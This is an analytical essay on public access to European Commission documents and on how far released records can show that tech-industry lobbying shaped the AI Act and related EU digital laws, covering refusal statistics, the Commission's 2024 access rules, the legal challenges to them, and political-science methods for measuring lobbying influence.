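The Commission took another approach to a request about the "Washington Group", a chat between von der Leyen and other leaders. Politico had mentioned the chat in an article about President Trump's tariff threats over Greenland. An applicant asked the Commission to release all the messages since 1 January 2026, list them, and preserve them in the meantime. On 5 March the Commission confirmed that there was "permanent informal and personal contact" between leaders, orally and in writing, but refused access, citing the protection of international relations and public security. On appeal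 it cited only international relations and declined to say whether it held the messages.

That reply is harder to attack than the one in the Pfizer case. The Commission has not claimed to hold nothing, so the applicant has no such claim to rebut, and no public interest can override the exception for international relations. The exception may well apply, because allies have obvious reasons to be discreet when discussing how to handle Washington. But the Commission still has to explain how disclosure would cause harm, which is difficult for messages it has not said it identified. The applicant complained that nobody had assessed the individual messages or considered releasing parts of them.

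The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 June 2026. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission dealt with a request for public access*, she asked to see any messages the Commission had identified, what steps it had taken at each stage, and how it had searched. Her staff's inspection could establish whether anyone saved the messages after the applicant expressly asked for them to be kept, even if the public never reads them.

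### Chatbot logs

Officials now also write to chatbots. In March 2025 New Scientist published prompts that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT. The magazine had requested his chat history under the Freedom of Information Act after he said in an interview that he used ChatGPT. His department first refused because the history mixed personal and official conversations, then released the official ones when the magazine narrowed its request.

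Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. He had also asked for definitions of terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter". The department said that his use of the tool did not replace advice from officials, and nothing in the released prompts contradicts that.

A chatbot log like this shows what a minister did not know and how he framed the question before anyone briefed him, which ministerial files rarely do. It also includes the date and the answer he read. A researcher could compare the chatbot's suggested wording with a later speech or draft. As with a lobbyist's paper, a match would not prove that the minister took the words from there, since chatbots often repeat phrases already in circulation. The answer to Kyle's question about businesses came from a product whose maker had a commercial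 interest in the subject, though nobody has suggested that the company shaped it.

Chatbot logs can be unavailable for the same reasons as text messages. A minister may use a private account that the department cannot search. Users can delete their chats or choose a temporary mode that leaves nothing in the history. In the EU, the Regulation's definition of a document seems wide enough to include a prompt about official work, but an applicant would still need to know that the conversation took place. Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT, but few officials disclose this.

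### Do access laws make officials write less?

Opponents of access laws often argue that officials who expect publication will write less down, or write more blandly, which is known as the "chilling effect". The Council made a version of this argument in the Access Info case, saying it needed space to negotiate, but EU judges rejected it. If the effect is strong, access laws reduce the evidence they are meant to release.

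Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London's Constitution Unit, a research centre on government, studied whether the UK's Freedom of Information Act had made advice less frank or records worse. For *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), they interviewed officials in several ministries, surveyed people who had made requests and analysed press stories based on released documents. They found little evidence of either effect, apart from isolated cases. Many officials thought that having no record of a decision was more dangerous than having to release one. The unit's later work on English local councils reached broadly similar conclusions.

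These findings rest largely on what people chose to tell interviewers. Officials who avoid writing things down have reason not to admit it, since good record-keeping is part of their job, and those who dislike the Act have reason to exaggerate its harm. In 2012 the House of Commons Justice Committee heard from former ministers and senior civil servants who were convinced that the effect was real, but it could not conclude with any certainty that the Act had had such an effect. The British evidence therefore makes a large, general effect unlikely. It is much weaker on the few politically dangerous decisions where officials would have most to fear from disclosure, which are often the ones researchers most want to reconstruct.

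Counting documents would not show whether officials kept fewer records because they feared disclosure. A file may also be thin because they were short of time or used to deciding things by phone. In July 2004 the Butler review, an official inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, criticised the informal way Tony Blair's government took decisions. The public's right to request documents under the UK's Freedom of Information Act began only in January 2005, so the Act explains at most part of that informality.

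A cleaner test compares full records of a committee's meetings from before and after its members learned that the public would read them. Such records exist for the committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its staff had taped meetings for years, but most members did not know until 1993 that transcripts had been kept. That year the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after the change. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) used software to analyse the transcripts and found that less experienced members came better prepared, with more data, but took less part in the free discussion of policy.

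So publicity can change what people say, for better and for worse. But because the committee's members could not switch off the tape, these studies cannot show how often people avoid leaving a record when they have the choice, as a minister with a phone does.

The Commission's checklist on Signal shows how hard it is to identify the motive. It dates from 8 July 2022, two months after Stevi asked for the Pfizer texts, which might suggest that officials were reacting to requests. But in April of that year Reuters had reported that someone had targeted senior Commission officials with spyware, which supports the Commission's account. The checklist is on the Commission's intranet and is not public. An applicant could request it together with the emails and drafts from its preparation, which might show whether the officials who wrote it were worried about access requests or spyware.

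## Which records are refused, delayed or never asked for?

Many records kept in the Commission's files don't reach the public. Officials refuse to release some, black out others and release others too late to matter, and nobody asks for the rest. The Commission publishes yearly figures on refusals, but they are easy to misread.

### What the official figures count

The European Commission registered 6,434 first requests and 697 confirmatory applications in 2025, according to its *Report on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026). The report's annex, *Statistics on the application of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026), gives first-stage outcomes for 18,239 documents. Officials released 5,198 in full (28.5 per cent) and 8,891 in part (48.7 per cent), and refused 4,150 (22.8 per cent).

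These are shares of documents, not requests, so one applicant who asks for 300 routine emails and gets them all affects the result as much as 300 applicants who get one each. The percentages can't include documents that officials say they do not hold, and they probably leave out most requests that ended before anyone examined a document. In 2025, 30 per cent of replies to first requests were "other replies", up from 9 per cent in 2021. That category covers requests that officials handled under different rules or closed because the applicant had not clarified the request or met a procedural requirement.

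In its article on the technology executives' letters, The Irish Times reported a Commission spokesman's figures of about 700 requests a year, with documents released in nearly 80 per cent of cases. The figure of 700 fits the number of appeals, since there are nine times as many first requests. The 80 per cent fits the first stage, where officials released 77 per cent of documents in full or in part. The statement therefore seems to combine two stages of the procedure, and it gives a share of documents as a share of cases. The newspaper was paraphrasing, so the mistake may be the spokesman's or the reporter's, and it did not make the Commission look better.

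On appeal, officials gave wider access to 844 of the 1,284 documents they reconsidered in 2025, or 66 per cent, which suggests that first replies are often too restrictive. Applicants presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the rate would be lower if everyone appealed. The documents reconsidered amount to about a tenth of the 13,041 that officials withheld wholly or partly at the first stage that year, so most refusals are final.

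### How much a partial release leaves to read

A document counts as partially released whether officials have redacted one phone number or everything except the date and letterhead. Suppose officials release three documents in full and five with only the heading legible, and refuse two more. The Commission would count eight of the ten as released in full or in part, although the applicant can read only three.

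Journalists say some of the documents they receive are heavily redacted. Pascal Hansens of Investigate Europe said a reply is sometimes "totally black, abstract" (Fanta, Sánchez Nicolás and Hansens, 2026, *The EU's new norm*). In an October 2026 letter, PEN International and other press organisations complained of documents "so heavily redacted that they communicate no clear information".

Such pages may not be typical. At the first stage, officials invoked exceptions 18,209 times in 2025, including 9,947 times for privacy, 2,522 for commercial interests and 1,010 for pending decisions. Officials can apply several exceptions to one document, and the tables count each one. But privacy was the only ground for at least 4,779 of the 13,041 withheld documents, because officials used the other exceptions only 8,262 times. They probably removed little more than names and email addresses from many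 of those 4,779.

The Commission's rules tell officials to disclose the names of commissioners, their advisers and staff at director level or above, and of chief executives and similar company heads, unless this might harm the person's legitimate interests. The rules don't require officials to name the lobbyist who wrote an email or the junior official who answered it, so a researcher often can't tell whether two letters came from the same person.

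At the Commission, a director can sign a reply that grants full access or removes only personal data nobody asked for, but anything more restrictive needs the signature of a director-general, the head of a department. If the Commission used the same distinction in its published figures, readers could see how many partial releases had substantive content removed.

### Slow replies

The Commission's report on 2025 does not include answering times. Fanta, Sánchez Nicolás and Hansens cite an official average for 2024 of 93 working days for an appeal, compared with a legal maximum of 30. Alexander Fanta is in dispute with the Commission over several of his requests, but the figure comes from the Commission.

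The yearly totals suggest a backlog of appeals. From 2021 to 2024 the Commission registered 2,013 appeals and sent 1,602 replies. In 2025 it registered 697 and sent 681 replies, so the backlog seems almost to have stopped growing, although one reply can answer several appeals. Appeals nearly doubled over the five years, while first requests fell by 24 per cent, perhaps because applicants found more material online or because some stopped asking.

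Some waits are much longer than the average. foodwatch's *Food-Labelling Case Exposes Risks on EU Transparency Rules* (2026) describes the consumer group's 2023 request for papers on a revision of the EU's food-labelling law, including the impact assessment. Access Info asked for the same papers in 2025 and then sued. The General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible, and Access Info appealed in July 2026, hoping for a ruling on the legal consequences when an institution misses its deadlines.

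### The journalists' survey

*Commission buries Gaza audits as EU top court faces transparency backlash* (Fanta, Sánchez Nicolás and colleagues, July 2026) reports a "home-grown" survey of journalists who request documents from EU institutions, which drew 35 responses. More than 70 per cent said institutions, mainly the Commission, often or always extended their deadlines. Eighty per cent said replies took between one and three months, and 7 per cent had waited more than six. Fifty-three per cent had sometimes or often abandoned a request. Seventy-three per cent said the institutions' practices often or always limited their ability to investigate.

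The newsletter's headline presented this as 70 per cent of Brussels reporters, which the survey cannot support. Campaigners for more openness ran the survey, and the respondents chose to take part. A reporter who has had trouble getting documents has more reason to answer than one who hasn't. The sample was also small. Seven per cent of 35 is two or three people, and no whole number of people out of 35 makes 53 per cent, so some respondents must have skipped that question.

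The answers are still useful for what the Commission's tables leave out. An abandoned request may appear in the statistics as a closed case or as a refusal that nobody appealed, with no sign that the applicant gave up. One respondent said it was no longer worth applying, because officials would not release anything newsworthy. Another said a trusted source in the Commission had handed over a document that the Commission had declared non-existent. Outsiders can't check that story, but such a wrong reply would never show up in official figures.

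The respondents named international relations, commercial interests and ongoing proceedings as the main grounds for refusal, whereas privacy is by far the most common ground in the Commission's tables. Both can be true, because a journalist who receives a document with a few names redacted probably doesn't think of that as a refusal, and because journalists ask about more contentious subjects than the average applicant.

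### The Commission's rules of December 2024

The Commission applies the access Regulation through its own detailed rules, which it replaced in 2024 with those in the annex to *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080*. These rules determine which documents officials look for and which they refuse without reading.

Officials search the documents that the Commission "holds". These are registered documents, plus any others that were created in an IT application the Commission owns and controls, are stored on the Commission's devices or cloud service, and are not purely personal. This definition is wider than the Commission's usual position that only registered documents count. Read literally, however, it excludes an email that a lobbyist wrote on a company's system unless an official registered it, although the Regulation covers documents that an institution has received.

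The rules list content that does not meet the Commission's test for registration, including successive versions of a preliminary document, such as a draft legislative proposal or impact assessment, and informal exchanges of views between staff. The mail system deletes unregistered emails after six months. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, the system had already deleted unregistered emails from before mid-May. To find out when a phrase entered a proposal, a researcher needs early drafts that staff do not have to register.

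The rules also list classes of document that officials presume to be confidential. One covers "procedures under the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act and comparable administrative procedures", alongside competition cases. Officials must refuse such documents unless the applicant demonstrates an overriding public interest. For some other classes, such as court cases, the presumption applies only while proceedings are ongoing. The entry for the two digital laws has no such limit, so on its wording the presumption continues after the investigation ends. The AI Act is not on the list, but the Commission could argue that enforcing it against a model provider is a "comparable" procedure.

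The entry covers enforcement of these laws, not their drafting. A company's letter about what the AI Act should require is still subject to the ordinary exceptions. In practice, companies argue about what a law means while the Commission is investigating them, so their arguments end up in a case file. In May 2025 an applicant on the AsktheEU website asked for material on how the Commission interpreted Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, particularly in its case against Meta. That article restricts how gatekeepers combine personal data. According to the applicant's appeal in *All material relating to interpretation of the DMA* (2025), the competition department refused everything, by analogy with merger, antitrust and state aid files.

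Presuming that a whole class of documents should stay secret can produce odd results. In 2024 Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, asked the competition department for papers from merger cases, including submissions by consultancies and lobbying firms working for large technology companies. The department refused them all, even those about the group's own communications with the Commission. The Ombudsman could not take up the group's complaint because the group is not based in the EU, but she opened an inquiry into the refusals on her own initiative. She is also examining why the Commission withheld its exchanges with TikTok about alleged manipulation of Romania's 2024 presidential election. According to Fanta and colleagues, the complaint in that case is that officials never properly considered whether the public interest in disclosure outweighed the reasons for secrecy.

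### The Commission's reasons

In its report covering 2024, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission said it had revised the rules to improve the "clarity, predictability and consistency" of its access policy. An internal briefing note of 27 November 2024, seen by Privacy International, describes the list of presumptions as codifying existing case-law.

That description fits much of the list, since EU judges have accepted presumptions for merger, antitrust and state aid files, but not the two digital laws, on which no court had ruled when the Commission adopted the rules. The analogy is reasonable for evidence that investigators collect from a company, since a Digital Markets Act case closely resembles an antitrust case. It is much weaker for documents that the law requires companies to publish, which is why the Ombudsman rejected it for X's risk report.

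The list also includes the opinions of the Commission's own lawyers, without treating those on draft laws separately. Since the Turco judgment, the Council has in principle had to disclose its lawyers' opinions on draft laws, and the Commission's rules give no reason for treating its own differently.

After it lost the Pfizer case, the Commission defended its approach to registration in its *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court*, pointing out that the judges had not called its registration policy into question. That was accurate, although they had also warned against using a lack of registration to defeat requests. Privacy International presents the December 2024 rules as a response to that loss. The rules came five months before the judgment, but three weeks after the hearing, which went badly for the Commission.

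Some of the changes favour applicants. The Commission must now publish the minutes of lobbyists' meetings with commissioners, their advisers and Commission managers. A document released to one applicant becomes available to everybody, and the Commission commits to putting it online. A researcher may therefore find a company's paper without requesting it.

### The two court challenges

Emilio De Capitani, Päivi Leino-Sandberg and Access Info Europe asked the General Court in early 2025 to annul parts of the European Commission's new access-to-documents rules. In Access Info's *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules* (2025), they object that the Commission has narrowed the definition of a document, added exceptions to the duty to register, required text messages to be deleted, restricted what counts as a legislative document and expanded the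 presumptions against disclosure. Their underlying argument is that access to documents is a fundamental right that only legislation can limit, so the Commission cannot restrict it through its own rules of procedure.

The Commission could answer that the treaties require each institution to set its own detailed rules on access, and that anyone it refuses can still go to court. The dispute is about whether the Commission's rules only organise how it handles requests or also limit applicants' rights. The list of presumptions seems harder to defend than the other provisions, because a presumption shifts the burden of proof.

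The judges may never reach that point. People who sue over general rules, rather than a refusal addressed to them, must first convince the court that the rules affect them directly. ClientEarth's *Request for Internal Review* instead used a procedure that lets environmental groups ask an EU institution to reconsider its own act. The Commission kept its rules, and the group sued on 22 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025). Its case concerns environmental information, which the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, gives the public a right to obtain. A victory on that ground might not help somebody asking about AI.

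As of February 2026, the court had not set dates for hearings or rulings in either case. It does not appear to have ruled since, and in late October the press organisations were still asking the Commission to revoke the rules. Until the court rules, an applicant who is refused access under the rules can sue over the refusal and argue that the rules are unlawful.

The Information Security Regulation, which the Commission proposed in 2022, could add another obstacle by letting officials mark many unclassified documents as "sensitive". Shari Hinds of Transparency International EU said a wider version under discussion would "basically be the end of access to documents in the EU". That seems too strong, since officials would still need one of the exceptions in the access-to-documents Regulation to refuse a request for a labelled document. But they may be quicker to look for an exception when they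 see the label.

### Who asks

The Commission records the type of applicant for each request, if the applicant chooses to state it. Dividing each group's appeals in 2025 by its initial requests that year gives a rough idea of how often the group contests a reply.

| Applicant | Share of first requests | Share of appeals | Appeals per 100 first requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental organisations | 8.3% | 17.8% | 23 |
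| Law firms and lawyers | 7.1% | 11.2% | 17 |
| Journalists | 15.2% | 21.1% | 15 |
| Citizens | 26.3% | 28.7% | 12 |
| Companies and business associations | 10.7% | 7.0% | 7 |
| Academics and think tanks | 9.9% | 6.0% | 7 |
| Not stated | 19.3% | 5.2% | 3 |

Campaign groups appeal more than three times as often as academics. Officials may refuse their requests more often, or the groups may ask for more sensitive papers or be more persistent. The tables can't separate these explanations because the Commission does not publish outcomes by type of applicant. The press organisations have asked it to publish regular figures for journalists.

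Academics make more requests than campaign groups but file only about a third as many appeals. Two-thirds of the documents reconsidered on appeal were disclosed more fully, so researchers are probably missing evidence they could have obtained by sending a letter.

The department that handles digital policy received about 360 first requests in 2025, down from about 555 the year before. Its share of all first requests fell from 8 per cent to 5.6 per cent, even though the Commission was preparing the Digital Omnibus that year and the industry was lobbying over the Code of Practice. The presumption against disclosing enforcement files may have put some people off.

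### Who gets answers

Clifton-Sprigg, James and Vujić (2020), in *Freedom of Information (FOI) as a data collection tool for social scientists*, tested whether British public bodies that answer requests differ from those that don't. In March 2017 they sent 47 police forces the same request for monthly counts of hate crimes by type and by the victim's ethnicity and nationality. All but one replied, taking 20 working days on average. Eighty-nine per cent provided at least some data, but only 45 per cent provided everything.

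In August 2018 researchers asked 162 universities about maternity leave. Only 78 per cent responded, although the law obliges them to. Of those, 66 per cent provided all the data, so the researchers got a complete answer from about half the universities.

They then checked whether the size, funding or staffing of a police force, or the make-up of the area it covers, predicted the result. For universities they used features such as income, salaries and league-table rank. With all the features in one model, none had a statistically significant effect. They concluded that data gathered this way are broadly representative of the bodies asked.

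The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The full model for the police covered 42 forces, so it could have detected only large differences. Some features of the local population, such as the share of white residents, did predict whether a force sent any data until the researchers added the other variables. A police force also has less reason to hide a table of crime counts than a ministry has to hide a company's letter. Most importantly, the study compared bodies that answer with bodies that don't, whereas in research on lobbying the greater danger is that a single body will release one kind of document and refuse another because of what the documents contain.

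The study provides little evidence on whether officials treat some applicants better than others. A researcher could test this by sending identical requests under different names, chosen at random, and comparing the replies. Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues divided most of the police requests among themselves at random, but all three were academics, so the comparison could not show how officials would have treated a campaigner or a company. They also had a local academic contact one force, Avon and Somerset, to see whether that would help, but one force is too few to tell.

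EU officials often know who is asking, because applicants must give their names and many state their profession. The difference in appeal rates could mean that officials treat some applicants worse than others, but it could equally mean that some applicants are more persistent.

### How a released file can mislead

Suppose the Commission holds 100 documents about a clause in a draft law, 50 of them letters from companies and 50 of them papers from national governments. Officials release 40 of the letters but only 5 of the papers, because they are more worried about upsetting governments. A researcher now has 45 documents, and 40 of them, or 89 per cent, come from companies, although the true share is half. Every document is authentic, but the file makes it look as if nearly all the input came from companies.

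A researcher can correct for the uneven release of company letters and government papers if the refusal lists what was withheld. Under the Commission's rules, a refusal must normally list the withheld documents at least by category. If a reply mentioned 45 more government papers, the researcher could count them but not read them. The real release rates are unknown because the Commission's tables do not separate company letters from government papers, and either type may be released more often. The Council gave De Capitani most of the migration papers he wanted, while the Commission has refused company letters as commercially sensitive.

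An applicant's choice of what to request can distort a file even when officials treat every document alike. Suppose the other 50 documents are letters from consumer and civil rights groups, and officials release 80 per cent of whatever anyone requests. An applicant interested in corporate lobbying asks for 45 company letters and 10 of the others, and receives 36 and 8. Company letters make up 82 per cent of the resulting file. The 40 group letters that nobody requested will not appear in any refusal letter.

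Much of the published record on the AI Act came from requests about particular companies. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for records of contacts with Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and TIME asked about OpenAI. These were sensible choices, because the companies are powerful, their letters are often private, campaign groups tend to publish their own demands, and a small organisation can't request everything. But a collection built to investigate corporate lobbying can't be used to measure how much of the lobbying was corporate. The consumer organisation BEUC came second only to Google in the early count of declared meetings, yet someone who read only the released letters would hardly know that it took part.

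Campaigners are also less likely to request letters from companies that interest them less. A published file with ten letters from Google and none from a European industrial firm may reflect who wrote to the Commission, or only which company the applicant named in the request. Campaign groups then choose which of the released documents to write about, and they rarely include dull letters in their reports.

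Companies and law firms made about 18 per cent of requests to the Commission in 2025, and they have little reason to publish what they receive, some of which may concern AI. If the Commission keeps its commitment to put released documents online, researchers will be able to read those papers, including ones no campaigner thought to request.

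## Do the records prove that lobbying changed the rules?

Even if the Commission put every letter about the AI Act online, readers would still have to work out whether the letters changed the law. Accounts of lobbying often merge three claims that need different evidence. Access means officials heard what a company wanted. Attainment means the law contains what the company asked for. Causation means the law would have been different if the company had not asked. For the Article 6(3) exemption from the AI Act's high-risk duties, the evidence is strongest for access, weaker for attainment and weakest for causation.

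| Claim | Records that bear on it | Evidence on the Article 6(3) exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Meeting lists, minutes, calendars, letters with a date of receipt | Strong: OpenAI and Microsoft sent papers to officials or governments during the negotiations |
| Attainment | Position papers, compared with successive drafts and the final law | Partial: providers keep their assessments on file, as Microsoft proposed, but must also register the systems, which it had not proposed |
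| Causation | Dated drafts, officials' internal notes, negotiators' instructions | Nobody has published a record of why the negotiators chose the wording |

Google, Microsoft and Meta had access to policymakers but still lost over the duty to publish a summary of training content. Lobbies can also influence policy without sending a letter. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives the example of farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates the farm lobby's reaction before it proposes a reform. Meeting lists and letters would not record this influence.

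### Why a lobby paper can match a law

One of the closest matches between a company's request and the Commission's proposal in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's study of the Digital Omnibus concerns cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise and track visitors. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires sites to ask for consent before storing them. Google asked the Commission to delete the article and leave cookies to the GDPR or, failing that, to add exemptions, such as one for sites that measure their own audience. The Commission proposed moving the rule into the GDPR wherever personal data is involved, with an exemption for sites that measure their own audience.

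Google's paper may still have changed nothing. The Commission had included a similar exemption in its draft ePrivacy Regulation of January 2017, which never became law, so officials may not have needed persuading. Microsoft also wanted the rule moved or loosened, and telecoms companies and publishers had lobbied against strict ePrivacy rules for years, so the Commission would have received those requests even without Google's. Google's paper also named a first choice and a fallback, so it would have matched several possible outcomes. Comparing requests with outcomes overstates the influence of companies that ask only for what they expect to get and understates the influence of those that ask for far more than they expect.

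Sometimes a government wants the same change as the companies lobbying it. The German government lobbied for the Omnibus clause on people who "abuse" their right to see their own data. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that technology companies were behind the idea, citing a paper dated 16 August 2025 that Google addressed to the German government. If they are right, the government's support was a result of the lobbying, not a separate explanation for the clause. Drafts of the German position from before that date could help test this claim.

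Industry wanted the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties, but unfinished standards could also explain it. The delay had wide support. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes it as the least controversial part of the amendment, and the Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*. The delay might well have passed without lobbying, though lobbying may also have helped produce the agreement.

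Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also started from changes the Commission had proposed and looked for companies that wanted them, a method that finds successful requests but misses failed ones. They match Meta's request to pause the whole AI Act, for example, with a delay to part of it. The Commission's proposal was also not the final law. In March 2026 the Parliament voted 569 to 45 for its own amendments, including a duty on providers to help improve their staff's understanding of AI, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

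Two of the associations quoted in the study were invited to respond to it. CCIA declined, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *CCIA did not respond*, and Dot Europe did not reply, according to the centre's *Dot Europe did not respond*.

### How political scientists measure influence

Dür describes influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences, so to claim that an actor had influence is to make a claim about causes. He distinguishes three ways of measuring influence.

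In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs the steps between a group's request and the decision, including whom the group met and how officials responded. Maria Green Cowles used this method in 1995 to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a forum of company heads, helped bring about the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the EU's single market. She relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing. The studies of released AI Act papers use a similar method. Their main difficulty is that some steps leave no accessible record, and a strict researcher may treat a gap in the file as evidence that nothing happened. Dür therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence.

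Preference attainment compares what each group wanted with what it got. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied it to 15 Commission proposals by measuring how far governments in four countries moved towards interest groups. If a group's ideal outcome is 10 on a ten-point scale, the responsible ministry starts at 4 and the government's final position is 7, the distance to the group shrinks from 6 to 3 and the group scores 3. If the ministry had started at 10 and the government had stayed there, the group would score 0 despite getting everything it wanted, because officials already agreed with it. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, Klüver (2009) proposed using statistical analysis of texts to compare groups' positions with the final policy.

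This method can detect secret lobbying, because influence should affect the outcome whatever channel a group used. But it does not show why the government acted, so it tends to attribute changes to lobbying when they had other causes. A simple count of wins can also understate a group's influence, because a group that wins on only a fifth of the clauses may have won on every clause it cared about.

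Researchers can also ask lobbyists, officials or outside experts who they think was influential, an approach Dür calls "attributed influence". The answers can cover every channel of influence, but they measure perceptions. Dür reports that on EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other side's influence. Companies sometimes give themselves credit. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote a court document in which Google described itself as "successful in slowing down and delaying" the ePrivacy reform. This is good evidence of what Google was trying to do, but weaker evidence that it caused the delay, because governments in the Council also disagreed about the reform for years.

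Process tracing tends to find too little influence and preference attainment too much, so Dür recommends combining methods where possible. Combined methods can still miss early influence. A company that persuades officials before they publish a proposal has no need to lobby afterwards, so a study that begins with the proposal will miss its influence. Schyns writes that large technology companies lobbied for self-assessment of high-risk systems while the Commission was first drafting the AI Act. The 2021 proposal already let most providers of such systems check their own compliance. To find out whether lobbying explains that choice, a researcher needs files from 2019 and 2020 more than records of the trilogues.

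A group can also fail to get what it wants but still prevent something worse. The final law alone would not show this, but an abandoned draft might.

### A test to pass and a smoking gun

In process tracing, a "hoop test" checks a condition that must hold if a claim is true. For example, a company's paper can have changed a clause only if the paper reached somebody involved in the drafting before the clause changed. Passing the test shows only that influence was possible.

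A "smoking gun" is evidence that would rarely exist unless the claim were true, such as an official's note adopting the company's wording for the draft. Finding such a note would nearly prove that lobbying changed the rules, but not finding one is only weak evidence that it didn't, because officials seldom write these notes even when they have taken a company's advice.

Invented but plausible numbers show the difference. Suppose companies lobbied on 1,000 clauses and their lobbying changed 300 of them. Before looking at evidence about a particular clause, a researcher would put the chance that lobbying changed it at 30 per cent. If lobbying did change it, the law has a 90 per cent chance of matching the company's paper. If lobbying did not, the chance is still 60 per cent, because officials, governments or other groups may have wanted the same thing. The chance of an official's note adopting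 the company's wording is 20 per cent if lobbying changed the clause and 1 per cent if it did not.

| What the researcher finds | Clauses changed by lobbying (300) | Other clauses (700) | Chance that lobbying changed the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law matches the company's paper | 270 | 420 | 270 of 690, or 39% |
| An official's note adopts the company's wording | 60 | 7 | 60 of 67, or 90% |
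| There is no such note | 240 | 693 | 240 of 933, or 26% |

A match is very likely when lobbying works, but it raises the estimate only from 30 to 39 per cent. The increase depends on how much more likely the evidence is with influence than without it. A match is one and a half times as likely with influence, and the note is 20 times as likely. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by these figures gives odds of 4.5 to 7 for the match and 60 to 7 for the note, or 39 and 90 per cent.

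A match between a company's request and the final law is stronger evidence of influence when the request is unusual. Many people wanted a delay to the AI Act, so a match on delay proves little. If the request was so unusual that it had only a 20 per cent chance of getting into the law without the company's influence, a match would raise the estimated probability of influence to 66 per cent. A copied mistake or an odd phrase would raise it further.

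A note can also be weaker evidence than it looks. An official who has already decided on a change may borrow a company's phrasing because it is convenient. If that happens in 5 per cent of cases without influence, instead of 1 per cent, the note raises the estimated probability of influence to 63 per cent rather than 90. Researchers therefore need to know what the official thought before reading the company's paper.

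If institutions refuse to release half of all such notes, finding none in the released file lowers the estimate only from 30 to 28 per cent. The absence of a note therefore gives a campaigner little reason to give up the claim and does little to clear the company.

People will disagree about the starting figure, which is a judgement. A sceptic might begin at 10 per cent and a critic of the industry at 50. A match would raise those figures to 14 and 60 per cent, leaving the two about as far apart as before. The note would instead raise them to 69 and 95 per cent, and both people would then think influence more likely than not. Published disputes about AI lobbying mostly concern matches, which helps explain why the same papers rarely change anybody's mind.

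### What interviews and text comparisons have found

Other methods avoid some of the gaps in the released files. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, meaning that they affect which problems policymakers discuss. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence through academic research in ten.

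Their answers suggest that a file of letters about one clause misses much of what companies do. But the researchers were collecting informed opinions, and a widespread belief that technology companies are powerful would produce similar answers. A more recent study of large AI companies has a related limit. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, among the most common mechanisms. The university describes this as an attempt to influence officials, which may not succeed.

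*Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) examines how companies tried to shape the Digital Services Act. They met officials, formed coalitions, advertised and paid for research, but the study found no sign that the large platforms had used their apps to mobilise European users against the law. Size helped companies get access to officials. Google reported 33 meetings with the Commission in 2020, while the office of Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible for competition and digital policy, offered an association of holiday-home firms only a meeting with a lower-ranking adviser. However, HERE Technologies, a small firm, did meet Vestager.

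Gorwa and colleagues did not try to measure what the lobbying achieved. The Commission's consultation alone drew responses from 2,863 stakeholders. The researchers write that even if one knew what every participant wanted at every stage, it would be hard to tie a change of mind to a particular meeting. They relied partly on released documents and on reports by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. When their account agrees with the group's, some of that agreement comes from shared sources and should not count as independent confirmation.

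*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, makes a larger text comparison between the AI Act and position papers from the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Lake kept 326 of the 440 papers that organisations submitted, after filtering for language and content. Lake then used fixed rules to pick out sentences expressing a view and sort them by theme, such as innovation, fundamental rights or oversight, grouped the papers by their mix of themes, and compared each group's mix with that of the final Act.

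The largest group, which concentrated on how regulation should work, included companies, universities, campaign groups and public authorities, so the groups did not follow the usual division between industry and campaigners. Lake found that themes such as oversight and administrative responsibility survived into the law better than broad ethical or strategic claims. He attributes this to "institutional filtering", in which legal drafting favours ideas that officials can turn into enforceable duties, whoever proposes them.

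That adds another possible explanation for a match. A company that employs lawyers to write draft clauses may succeed more often because its requests are already in legal form, even if officials pay it no special attention. Being able to afford lawyers is still an advantage. Lake's result is partly an effect of the method, because a law consists mainly of duties and procedures, and papers about those will resemble it more than papers about values. The method also compares themes rather than particular clauses, so a paper demanding stricter oversight and one demanding looser oversight could look alike. Lake explicitly distinguishes alignment from influence.

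### The case for influence

*Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* (Kausche and Weiss, 2025) contains the most developed academic argument that lobbying shaped an EU technology law. It traces the Digital Services Act from its announcement in 2020 to its adoption in 2022, focusing on Google and Meta. It draws on 214 documents, including drafts, records of lobby meetings, trilogue papers and press reports.

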